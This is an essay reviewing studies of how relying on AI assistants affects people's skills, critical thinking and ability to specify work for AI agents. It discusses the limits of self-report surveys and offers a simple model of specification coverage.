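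The junior lawyers don't seem to have lost anything compared with colleagues who never had the tool. But they kept the least of the benefit, even though AI had helped them most while they had it. This may be because a senior lawyer can tell why a suggested clause is better than hers and use the idea again, while a junior lawyer just accepts it. Experience isn't always necessary to keep some of the benefit, though. When the AI assistant in the customer-support study broke down, agents kept part of the speed they had gained with it, and the least experienced had gained the most.

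Most of these studies lasted minutes or months, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that suggests AI use was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper attributes this difference to selection, because contests without AI select people who used AI to practise more effectively and exclude those who used it instead of practising. These are correlations, and practice records can't prove how somebody used AI. But they suggest that two people can produce the same work with AI while only one becomes a better programmer.

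### What people say about their own thinking

Surveys reach more people than experiments do, but they measure what people report about themselves. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) describes a survey by Lee and colleagues in which 319 knowledge workers reported on 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do it, or to evaluate the AI's answer, reported more.

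Lee and colleagues asked what people did on particular tasks, not how well they could have thought if they had tried, so their results don't show that trusting AI makes people worse at thinking. Someone who asks for a routine thank-you letter, for example, may trust the AI and think little about the result because the letter doesn't need much thought.

In another survey, which Riva and colleagues summarise, Gerlich found that the more often people used AI, the lower their critical thinking scores. The survey had 666 participants, and the journal has since published a correction. The scores rested on self-reports, and cognitive offloading statistically accounted for the link, which sounds like an explanation of how AI causes harm. But a survey taken at one time can't establish that. Let U be AI use, O offloading and C critical thinking. In a simple linear model where offloading accounts for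 the whole link, the correlations satisfy

r(U, C) = r(U, O) × r(O, C)

The equation is the same if the causes run the other way, and people who think less critically offload more and therefore use AI more. To find out which direction is right, researchers would have to follow people over time or randomly assign who gets AI.

Self-report is still useful for learning what people notice and believe, such as whether workers feel they put in less effort or rarely check a certain kind of output. It is a poor guide to whether their abilities have changed. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI scored higher on the test than students without it, but rated their knowledge no higher. At the end, the students who hadn't had AI guessed that it would have raised their own scores by 25.5 percentage points, while the actual effect on that test was 3.9.

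Many studies of AI's effect on thinking rely on self-reports. Akgun and Toker surveyed 891 students and measured critical thinking with one yes-or-no question, which asked whether they had ever thought critically while using AI on an academic task. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) gathered 584 empirical papers, but only 21 were about AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review deliberately included only papers about harm, so it can't show whether harm is more common than benefit.

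### Whether delegating is practice at specifying

The experiments on teaching suggest that practice at specifying does little unless something points out what is missing. People who delegate more may get more practice. A programmer who once wrote one feature a week may now describe ten, and find out the same day what she forgot to say. But if she forgets to mention late payments and the agent handles them correctly anyway, she never learns that she left them out.

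Agents can also take over part of the specifying, as Claude does when it interviews Shihipar about a job. Such an interview could take away practice that a beginner needs, or it could work like the hints in the Tetris tutor and teach her what to ask herself next time. No study seems to have tested which happens.

The pessimistic view is that heavy users lose the knowledge that specifying requires, or never acquire it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) calls it ironic that AI may erode the expertise people need to write good prompts and review the output. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. The trial with Trio supports this view for beginners. The evidence is much weaker for people who already know their field, since the Norwegian doctors lost nothing measurable and the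 senior patent lawyers gained. Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions also suggests that directing an agent takes only moderate expertise, so an expert might lose some expertise before her requests got noticeably worse.

Both views could be right about the same person. Let k be the share of a job's requirements that she knows about, and s the share of those that she remembers to state. Her specification then covers

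k × s

of what the job needs. Delegating might raise s while lowering k. Suppose a manager knows 80% of the requirements and states half of them, so she covers 40%. After a year of delegating she states 70% of what she knows, but she has fallen behind in her field and knows only 60%. She now covers 42%, slightly more than before. A newcomer who spent the same year delegating might also state 70% of what he knows. If he knows only 30% of the requirements, he covers 21%.

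The numbers are invented, but k and s can be measured separately. A researcher could ask someone to write a specification unaided, then show them a list that mixes real requirements with plausible false ones and see which they recognise as real. A manager who left out the rule about late payments but recognises it on the list needs practice in stating requirements, while one who doesn't recognise it needs to learn more about accounts.

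Riva and colleagues propose that people who are still learning try a task themselves before AI helps. They present this as an idea to test, and warn that it may only slow everyone else down. The trainee accountant could apply it to specifications as well as to the accounts. He would write down everything he thinks the script must do before letting the agent ask him questions. When the agent asks about a payment that crosses the end of the month, he can see that his list doesn't mention one, and reconcile that month by hand to find out why it matters.
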